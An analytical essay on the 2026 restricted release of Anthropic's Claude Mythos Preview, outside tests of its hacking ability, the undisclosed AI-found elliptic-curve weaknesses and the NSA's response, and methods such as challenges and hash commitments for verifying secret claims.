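On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic feared that attackers would use such a model before anyone could repair the flaws. It therefore gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay.

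Anthropic released far more than a bare claim about the model, including a 244-page description of its abilities and safety tests. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published such a document without putting the model on sale. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains several flaws that programmers had already repaired. One had let anybody crash a computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Its previous best model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

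But less than 1 per cent of the flaws had been repaired. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding details of the rest made some claims hard to verify, so they published commitments, short codes that readers could check against the details once they were released. The figure of "thousands" also involved some extrapolation. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them. These reports may not have been typical, since Anthropic sends the most severe ones for human review.

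Sceptics thought the claims about Anthropic's Mythos model were hype. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model while telling people "you can't evaluate it yourself". This critic accepted some of the results but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom others had accused of spreading alarm about the model, put himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

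Anthropic had plenty to gain from a frightening reputation. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and that it then filed to go public. A shortage of computers could also have made a limited release convenient. When Anthropic launched a similar model for everyone in June, it rationed subscribers' access because it expected very high demand. But restricting the model meant turning away customers who would have paid for it.

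### What outside tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model within weeks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute thought would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed to finish another simulated attack, on an industrial system.

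The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly protected networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. In May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

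Some of the disagreement about whether Mythos Preview was overhyped arose because there were two versions of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release and had not caused a catastrophe, did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of all the public evidence the research group could find, points out that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic's partners had. Other tests were too easy to separate the two models. Sceptics could therefore compare the published scores correctly and still underestimate Mythos Preview.

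Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one scale. Most of the tests measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into an attack. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some scores came from Anthropic's own tests, but the British simulations also showed a large jump. The evidence supports this part of the claim, which mattered most to the decision to restrict the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name the ability to build complete attacks as one of Anthropic's main reasons for the restriction.

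The claim about finding flaws is harder to assess. The number of serious flaws on public record at 21 well-known organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic's partners were also spending far more on the search, helped by credits from Anthropic, and Epoch AI could not tell how many of the flaws an older model would have found for the same money. AISLE, a start-up, said that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This only partly supports the sceptics, because recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is easier than finding it in a whole program.

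The most disappointing result came from curl, widely used data-transfer software that its maintainers had already examined with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools did. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new types of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models had already been very good at finding flaws, and that the new one's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

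Nobody has tested the claim that an unrestricted release would have done great harm, because Anthropic restricted access to the model. Epoch AI predicted from the model's abilities that, with wide access, organisations would probably have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

### From restriction to general release

Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations on 2 June 2026. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop". A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone and said that its safeguards were "robust enough for a general release".

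A critic can reasonably suspect that Anthropic lowered its estimate of the danger once it had a product to sell. It had been testing Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch, so its statement of 2 June was misleading about how far off a release was. But the safeguards it released were cruder than the strong and precise ones it had said in early June that it wanted. Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry, and many harmless ones about security, to a weaker model. Anthropic may have decided to accept annoying some customers so that it could release the model earlier.

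The same safeguard can serve both safety and a company's commercial interests. Fable 5 also handed over to the weaker model when it detected attempts at distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing one's answers. Anthropic said that copies could spread dangerous abilities without any safeguards. Copies would also compete with Anthropic's products.

After the release, the public could check that Fable 5 was very capable in general, but they could not check the disputed claim because safeguards stopped the model from making any progress on hacking tests. Only approved organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, and *Behold Mythos!* noted that no independent evaluations of it were available at the time. In October Anthropic let more security professionals apply for access, but it still chose who could repeat the most important tests.

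Anthropic was itself an outsider on 12 June, when the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from both new models. The order forced it to suspend the models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It believed that officials had heard of a way round the safeguards, but said the demonstration it saw had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' models could also find.

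The government's motives were as hard to separate as a company's. It cited national security, but it had also been quarrelling with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Access returned after about two weeks. Bove reports that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release, which would let both sides see a model before a similar dispute began.

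### Access, delay and cost

| Case | What outsiders could examine | How soon | Visible cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The full model | Nine months | Ridicule, but few lost sales |
| GPT-4 | The model, but not how OpenAI made it | At once | None |
| DeepMind's papers | Those that passed review | Six months or more for strategic papers | Some unhappy researchers |
| Safe Superintelligence | Nothing | No date | No income from products |
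| Mythos Preview | The model, for approved organisations | At once for partners, within weeks for UK testers | Lost sales and up to $100 million in credits |

The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it set the prices, and large customers came to rely on its model by using them. Anthropic also lost sales for only two months. Neither expense is a strong costly signal, since a company with an overrated model might have been willing to pay both for the publicity.

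Anthropic took a greater risk by giving the model to 50 organisations and a government laboratory, which could have contradicted a false claim. Several partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic and so had some reason to report favourably. But curl's lead maintainer published an unflattering result, which makes the favourable reports more believable, because people with access could evidently say when the model disappointed them.

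Safe Superintelligence has gone without income for longer than Anthropic did. This is poor evidence about its research, because a company with no workable ideas would also have nothing to sell.

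## Indirect evidence and the undisclosed cryptography findings of 2026

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, outside testers could still use the model, but the public could not examine the mathematical weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. Outsiders did have indirect evidence, which is what the holders of a secret do, recommend or leave out. Cryptographers began drawing conclusions from it within hours of the announcement.

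### The published lattice papers

The secret findings are easy to confuse with research that Anthropic published on 30 November. That research concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattices underlie the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM (for exchanging secret keys) and ML-DSA (for digital signatures). An internal Claude model had found, among other results, a new theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed the work to the US government and to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before releasing it. Anthropic said the work had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

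The panel concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. On 3 December NIST said it had assessed the research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST did not mention the private disclosures and that its reassurance seems to cover only the published work.

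Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes the two results mentioned earlier. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other improves attacks on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Unlike MIRI, which withheld its work by default, Anthropic published attacks in July and November and withheld a finding from October. This suggests that Anthropic, or the government it was consulting, saw a difference between that finding and the published attacks.

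### What officials and companies announced

On 2 December the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. In a separate release that day, the NSA wrote that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster move to post-quantum standards. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

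The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two official statements. They can both be true, because denying that a threat is "immediate and widespread" leaves room for one that is immediate but narrow, such as an attack that only a few governments could afford. The joint statement was for the general public, while the NSA's release was for people who run classified and military networks, who have to worry about the enemies who could pay for such an attack.

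On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their findings. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm and refused to say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

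Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, was a little more definite. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was "new" and "valid", according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (6 December 2026). Whitehouse's testimony is useful because the centre has its own experts, but he did not say whether they had checked the mathematics or relied on the NSA's briefing.

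### What RSA and elliptic curves do

Most of the internet's older public-key cryptography uses either elliptic curves or RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. People use both to agree on secret keys and to sign messages so that others can confirm who sent them.

Elliptic-curve cryptography starts from a point on a curve and a rule for "adding" two points to get a third. A user picks a huge secret number, adds the starting point to itself that many times and publishes the resulting point. A computer can do this quickly by repeated doubling. To add a point to itself a million times, it needs only 19 doublings and 6 further additions. Working backwards from the published point to the secret number is much harder, and the system's security depends on that difficulty.

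The most common curves, P-256 and Curve25519, use secret numbers about 256 bits long. The best published attacks on them need roughly $2^{128}$ steps, so cryptographers say these curves offer 128 bits of security. The larger curve P-384 offers 192 bits. RSA needs a key of about 3,072 bits to offer 128 bits of security.

The companies said "weaknesses", which in such a system can be almost any size. If an attacker could perform a billion billion steps a second, an attack of $2^{128}$ steps would take about 11 trillion years. A discovery that cut the number to $2^{100}$ would still leave an attack that took 40,000 years, although many cryptographers would call the curve broken. At $2^{80}$ steps, the attack would take two weeks.

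### Reading the NSA's list

*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), published on 2 December by Filippo Valsorda, who had offered the bounty for the NIST curve seeds, interprets the agency's guidance by examining what it flagged and what it left unchanged. Flyorov had read American physics journals in a similar way, but his only evidence was a gap in what they published.

The NSA told operators to look for several kinds of cryptography in their systems, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the EdDSA signature scheme, and pairing-based cryptography, which uses special curves. The first category includes P-256. EdDSA usually means Ed25519, which is built on Curve25519, and most pairing-based systems also work with groups of points of about 256 bits. Valsorda noticed that these items had 256-bit curves in common, and that the NSA had not flagged RSA. The NSA recommended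 RSA with 3,072-bit keys or P-384 as a stopgap for systems that cannot upgrade yet.

He also thought an attacker would not need a quantum computer. A new quantum method would pose little threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and officials had mentioned no such advance. He concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

The same day, Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer, objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade earlier (int08h, 2026, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*). Matishak and Martin also report that none of the flagged methods was approved for these government systems, and that the NSA did not describe any of them as broken. An official who copied out the unapproved methods would have produced much the same list, so the list would be nearly as likely if the discovery concerned something else.

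Other parts of the guidance are harder to explain as old policy, so they give outsiders more information than the parts that repeat it. The NSA allowed 2,048-bit RSA in some legacy systems but made no such exception for P-256, even though P-256 is stronger by the usual estimates. It also accepted a hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to defeat both. Valsorda says that accepting the hybrid went against all the NSA's previous recommendations, and he took it as a sign of haste because the hybrid is already widely available.

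Google provided a further clue on 3 December. According to int08h, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys from certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for websites, on 15 March 2027. Kobeissi's objection does not apply here, because Chrome had no ten-year-old policy against P-256. Google may have been reacting to the NSA's guidance like everyone else, but it had also worked closely enough with the agency that the two had discussed pausing Google's own research.

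Valsorda's reading soon gained support. On 7 December The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography (summarized in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, 2026). Some sources said that the attack was not merely theoretical and needed no quantum computer, and one said that it seemed to affect only a weaker version of the technology. Valsorda seems to have been right about the type of cryptography, and perhaps about the size of the curves. But the newspaper could not determine how severe the weakness was, and the difference between "likely broken" and "significantly weaker" matters greatly to someone deciding what to replace first.

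### Prince, Joyce and Schneier

Others offered advice or information without showing its source. On 2 December Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that the matter was serious. Constantin reported the next day in *Prince* (2026) that Prince had told engineers to assume that RSA was affected as well as elliptic curves.

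Prince's advice is weak evidence that RSA has a new flaw. Advice to "assume" a flaw can be sensible even if RSA is probably fine, since quantum computers also threaten RSA and everyone will have to replace it eventually. The NSA's recommendation of RSA as a stopgap is evidence against a new flaw. The agency was advising its own government's most sensitive networks, and would have endangered them by recommending a method it knew to be failing. Dual_EC_DRBG is a poor precedent for the NSA knowingly recommending a weak method, because the agency held the key to that backdoor, whereas anyone might rediscover a mathematical weakness in RSA.

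Soghoian quotes Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, as saying that people were reading too much into the advisories and that the move was a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Joyce did not deny that the companies had found something. He and Valsorda disagree mainly about how fast to move. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports views somewhere between theirs. On 3 December, the people Geller consulted saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still told businesses to upgrade quickly.

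The same day, Bruce Schneier added a note to his post about the advisory. He wrote that he had heard from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken, but that he didn't know the details, "and they matter". He reminded readers that cryptographers use "broken" in an unusual sense. The note is stronger evidence than an anonymous post because Schneier has a long-standing reputation to lose and presumably knew who the source was. But readers can't tell whether the source had seen the mathematics or had only read Valsorda's post and found it convincing. If the source was also one of The New York Times' sources, the two reports are largely one piece of evidence.

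### Did the NSA already know?

On 4 December Andy Wang proposed that the companies had rediscovered something the NSA had known for years. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) starts from the agency's 2015 revision of its list of approved algorithms. The revision dropped P-256, so elliptic curves now needed 192 bits of security, while RSA needed only 128. The NSA also told suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves to wait for post-quantum methods rather than spend much on the switch. Later it resisted hybrids that paired a post-quantum method with an elliptic curve. Wang thinks this all makes sense if the agency knew that smaller curves were weak. He adds that the agency could be so confident that P-384 was still safe only if it had been familiar with the attack for a long time. According to Wang, the cryptographer Alfred Menezes, who had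 co-written a paper about the puzzling 2015 change, suspects the same.

Each of these facts has a more ordinary explanation. The 2015 list had to cover top secret information, for which the NSA had already required P-384. The NSA said it was keeping RSA because old systems would stay in use longer than planned. It said it was turning away from elliptic curves because of progress in quantum computing, and Wang accepts that a quantum computer would need fewer resources to break them than to break RSA, though neither was remotely possible in 2015. The agency objected to hybrids as needlessly complicated. Valsorda thinks its sudden acceptance of one supports that explanation, since an agency that knew Curve25519 was worthless would have had little reason to care whether hybrids were used.

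Wang also relies on the sweeping assumption that by November 2026 a language model could produce every mathematical result humans have ever discovered. He needs it to rule out the possibility that the NSA secretly knows of a weakness in lattices. GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key methods secret for decades, so Wang's theory is not far-fetched. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as "new" counts against the theory only slightly, because an official protecting an old secret would have said the same. Soghoian calls the question of who found the weaknesses first the one "underneath all of this", and says that only people with access to classified information can answer it.

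If Wang is right, at least one government could already have been reading some ordinary users' messages before October 2026, and the companies' secrecy would be protecting those users only from everyone else. Whether Wang is right also affects how much to trust the NSA when it asks companies to stop looking for such weaknesses.

### Grave, minor or empty

The clues can be weighed against three hypotheses, which are that the finding is grave, minor or empty. A grave finding would let a rich government break some cryptography in current use. A minor finding is correct but leaves that cryptography safe in practice. An empty finding is wrong. The figures below are guesses at how likely each clue would be if each hypothesis were true.

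| Clue | Grave | Minor | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies report finding weaknesses separately | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Anthropic publishes its lattice results but withholds these | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The companies bring their own migration forward by years | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| AI companies pause cryptography research | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The NSA accepts a hybrid it used to oppose | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
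| Official statements seem to conflict | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The first clue almost rules out the possibility that the findings are empty. Two teams with different models are unlikely to make the same mistake, and such fierce competitors have no obvious reason to vouch for each other's errors. The clue is a little weaker if, as The New York Times reports, Anthropic made the discovery in October and OpenAI "largely" replicated it in November. If OpenAI knew what Anthropic had found, or even that it had found something, the second discovery was easier. A replication would still be good evidence that the mathematics is right, but almost no evidence of whether the finding is serious, because minor results replicate just as well.

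The companies' migration is expensive, but less so than it looks, because they were going to replace their cryptography within several years anyway and are paying only to do it sooner. Customers would also ask awkward questions if the companies urged everyone else to hurry but did not hurry themselves.

The pause first became public on 30 November, when The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. Chen feared a breakthrough that could, in words quoted by int08h, "melt the internet". An internal order is usually better evidence than a press release because its author wants to direct employees, not impress outsiders. But Chen was talking about what researchers might find next. He listed problems underlying RSA, elliptic curves and lattices, so outsiders can't tell from the order which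 one had a new weakness. Later reports said the pauses came at the NSA's request, which makes them evidence of the agency's opinion more than of OpenAI's.

Several offices describing an uncertain finding to several audiences can be expected to make conflicting statements. Such conflicts are about equally likely whether the finding is grave or minor.

Suppose an outsider begins with odds of 1 to 4 that the finding is grave rather than minor. That seems reasonable because none of Anthropic's published attacks affected systems in use, although a company will publish its harmless results first. Four of the clues each double the odds. If the clues were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 16, to 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance that the finding is grave.

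The four clues are clearly not independent. The NSA advised the companies on what to disclose, asked them to pause their research and wrote the guidance. If its experts decided in October that the finding was grave, that judgment alone could explain all four clues, whether or not it was correct. If the clues count as one, they double the odds only once, to 1 to 2, which is a 33 per cent chance. The right figure is probably between this and the one for independent clues, because Anthropic and OpenAI employ people who can assess the mathematics themselves. The New York Times' sources, who said that the attack was not just theoretical, should raise the figure further.

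Even the timing of the advisory can be explained without secret findings. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA published it a month before the 1 January deadline for its newer list of approved algorithms. The NSA had also announced new post-quantum measures in the autumn, following an executive order in June. Officials would have urged people to hurry in December whatever the AI companies had found, so only the reference to new discoveries and the changes of policy count as evidence.

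NIST's next timetable for retiring older cryptography should be more informative. NIST said on 3 December that it would soon publish one with earlier dates. If the timetable retires P-256 years before RSA, the difference will be hard to explain by quantum computers alone. If it treats the two alike, that will count somewhat against Valsorda's reading.

### The cost of saying a little

Soghoian complained that the public had to rely on "analysis and breadcrumbs". NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, had published one short statement that named no algorithm. Academic cryptographers had mostly kept quiet. He understood that those who knew the details had promised secrecy and would lose access to further information if they talked, so their silence gave outsiders no reassurance. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

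Investors reacted before anyone knew what was wrong. Bitcoin, whose owners sign transactions with an elliptic curve, fell to a two-year low by 3 December. The Rupture Brief reports that it rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 when the companies published their statement on 5 December, even though they had not mentioned bitcoin or its curve, and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Stone (2026) writes in *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* that, as of 8 December, no company or agency had said that bitcoin's curve was affected. Stone thought ordinary holders were in more danger from fraudsters offering to "migrate" their coins.

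Soghoian worried more about a rushed upgrade. He compared it to the repairs programmers made before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A hurried change to cryptography can take down the systems it is meant to protect, and he cited a recent outage at the US aviation regulator as an example of the havoc network changes can cause. Operators can be right to act on a claim they doubt, but the case for doing so is weaker if acting quickly is itself dangerous.

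Some people did receive specific warnings. On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency Ethereum, advised users of privacy services such as Tornado Cash to withdraw their money. According to *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026), the foundation said that today's computers could attack the cryptography behind those services, but that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. Stone identifies the elliptic curve involved as BN254. It is unclear whether the foundation knew anything about the AI companies' findings or reached its conclusion independently.

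Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, extended the warning to another curve, BLS12-381, which the computers that maintain Ethereum use to sign new blocks. He said the curve was no longer in a "comfortable security range" and that a government might be able to break it (EconoTimes, *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures*, 6 December 2026). The next day, *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that Ethereum's developers had sped up their plans for a post-quantum replacement but had no date for it.

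### Naming the algorithm

Buterin also called on the AI companies to specify which cryptography was at risk. They could name the affected algorithms and say roughly how much security each had lost, without describing how to attack them.

Defenders would benefit a good deal from knowing which algorithm is affected. Suppose an organisation has 400 systems that use P-256 and 600 that use RSA, and enough staff to replace 100 a month. If it knows that only P-256 is affected, it can fix every vulnerable system in four months. If it doesn't know, and replaces systems in no particular order, it will have fixed only about 160 of the 400 by then. Defenders also need to know the extent of the weakness. If breaking one key costs $100 million, an embassy should replace its vulnerable systems quickly, but a dental practice doesn't need to hurry.

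The case for delay is that naming the weak curve would also help attackers. Mathematicians and AI models can look for weaknesses in many places, and they could concentrate their search if officials confirmed that a particular curve had one. According to The New York Times, American officials mainly fear that China could use enormous computing power to find the same weakness, then decrypt material it has been stealing for some 15 years. Upgrading now does not protect messages that an enemy has already copied, but each month of delay helps protect them.

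But the delay may be short. Anthropic and OpenAI reached the result within about a month of each other and warned in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Wang expected a Chinese model to find it within a year. The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

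The argument against naming the algorithm also grew weaker during the week. Valsorda had pointed to 256-bit curves within hours of the guidance, and by 7 December a national newspaper was reporting that elliptic curves were affected. Foreign governments could read both, so from then on withholding the name confused ordinary operators more than it hindered a capable enemy. Official confirmation might still persuade a cautious government that the search was worth the effort.

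It is harder to decide whether to disclose the extent of the weakness. A rival could learn from an exact figure how much it stood to gain, and perhaps get a hint of what sort of method to look for. Whitehouse came close to a compromise on 4 December, when he told reporters that there was no current concern about criminals using AI to carry out an attack and that it would remain "the domain of national security". That was enough to reassure people whose work doesn't involve national security, such as dentists, but he did not say which systems an embassy should replace first.

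### Limits on further research

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules for cryptography research that uses AI. In the version published by The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two unnamed sources said that people in the industry might need security clearances for sensitive work. They said the agency might also require that it see any significant finding first, and might want companies to limit what their customers could do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

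OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that day that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". A critic quoted in the headline of Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) replied that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Soghoian thought telling AI companies to stop was unwise and would not work. He wanted the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also wanted NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA. He criticised the process officials use to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying, calling its scales "tilted".

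One American official told The New York Times that the NSA did not believe it had the legal authority to impose such rules. The newspaper also gave a milder account than Reuters, reporting that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine further work to small teams that coordinated closely with it. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it was not slowing AI. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill might still treat a request as an order.

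Giving the NSA a first look would also make indirect evidence less useful. Valsorda drew some comfort from the lattice papers because they suggested that the AI companies were examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and had found nothing worse than a purely theoretical attack. That inference works only if the companies would have published, or at least announced, a more serious finding. If the NSA can hold back such findings before anyone else hears of them, a year without reports of serious attacks will be much weaker evidence that the new standards are sound.

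## Ways to check a claim without publishing it

Cryptographers would have had less reason to search the NSA's guidance for clues if Anthropic and OpenAI had given them something to check. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues call AI developers trustworthy when they routinely supply enough evidence for their claims. A developer can do this even for a secret result, because there are ways to show that you have a result without revealing it, including one that mathematicians were using five centuries ago.

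### Solving problems set by others

In the early sixteenth century Scipione del Ferro, a lecturer at Bologna, discovered how to solve equations of the form $x^3 + ax = b$. He published nothing, but he taught the method to his student Antonio Maria del Fiore, who later boasted that nobody else could solve such equations. In 1535 Fiore challenged the mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia to a public contest in which each man set problems for the other. Tartaglia quickly solved all of Fiore's problems, and Fiore solved none of Tartaglia's.

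Spectators could judge the result without seeing Tartaglia's method. Someone who can't solve $x^3 + 6x = 20$ can still check that 2 is an answer, since 8 plus 12 is 20. A challenge works when answers are hard to find but easy to check, and when the person who picks the problems, like Fiore, doesn't want the solver to succeed.

Fiore's defeat is harder to interpret. He had del Ferro's method, but it solved only one kind of equation, and Tartaglia set him other kinds. A spectator who concluded that Fiore had been bluffing would have been wrong. Failure to solve a problem counts heavily against a claim only if the claimant said he could solve that kind of problem.

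The contest also put Tartaglia's secret at risk, because others learned from it that he had a method. Gerolamo Cardano pressed him for the method, and Tartaglia shared it in 1539 after Cardano promised to keep it secret. Cardano published it in 1545.

A codebreaking claim would suit a modern challenge well. Suppose a company says it can break a certain elliptic curve. Outsiders could run the next day's newspaper headlines through a hash function and turn the output into a point on the curve, so nobody, including them, would know the secret number behind the point. If the company found the number, anyone could check it in a fraction of a second.

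But this challenge would reveal which curve is weak, and it would miss a weakness too small to exploit, such as an attack that takes $2^{100}$ steps instead of $2^{128}$. The outsiders could instead use a smaller curve that the usual attack would break in about $2^{80}$ steps. If the new attack reduced the exponent by the same proportion, it would need about $2^{62}$ steps, which a rich company could manage. The outsiders would then have to judge whether the method also works on larger curves.

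### Commitments

A commitment fixes a hidden text so that its owner can't change it before releasing it. A company that wanted to record a finding about P-256 would go through these steps:

1. Write down the finding in full.
2. Add a salt, which is a long string of random characters.
3. Put the text and the salt through a hash function, which turns them into a short code.
4. Publish the code somewhere that other people will keep dated copies of it.
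5. Later, release the text and the salt, so that anyone can hash them and compare the result with the code.

With a good hash function, nobody can work out the text from the code. Nobody knows how to find two texts with the same code either, so the company can't substitute a better finding later. The salt protects short or predictable texts. If the company hashed only the words "P-256 is weak", a rival could replace "P-256" with the name of every common algorithm, hash each version, and find the match in under a second. With 256 random bits of salt, the rival would have to guess those too.

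If the text a company releases matches the code it published earlier, outsiders know that the company had the text by the day it published the code. If this technique had existed in 1973, publishing such a code then would have settled the dates of GCHQ's public-key papers.

Outsiders cannot tell from a commitment whether the text behind it is right, since people can commit to a false proof or a blank page. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the files behind their commitments for Claude Mythos Preview's undisclosed flaws "could be empty".

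A bluffer can also commit to many guesses and open only the ones that come true. Suppose a bluffer publishes 100 codes, each hiding a guess that a different program has a serious flaw, and each guess has a 2 per cent chance of coming true within a year. The chance that at least one comes true is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87 per cent. The bluffer can then open that one and ignore the other 99. An honest group can rule this out by listing all its commitments in one place and promising in advance to open every one, so that outsiders can count any that stay closed.

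### The hashes Anthropic has opened

In May 2026 Anthropic started such a list, a public ledger with one hash for each software flaw that its models had found and that it had reported or planned to report. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash, and it marks the ones it withdraws. To check an opened entry, a reader downloads the file behind it, hashes it and compares the result with the published hash. The files' listed contents include no random salt, but this matters little because a rival would have to guess every word of a long technical description and the exact time it was created.

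The rule against removing hashes makes selective opening only partly visible. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before opening it, readers see only a code and a date, and never learn what the finding was. In early September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 245 withdrawn entries out of 2,736, or 9 per cent. Some were probably mistakes, but Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw turns out to be already known or when an edit to the file changes its hash.

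The dates are also weaker evidence than they look, because each entry's commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or listed the hash (Anthropic, 2026). The first copy of the ledger entry saved by someone outside Anthropic is better evidence of when Anthropic had the finding.

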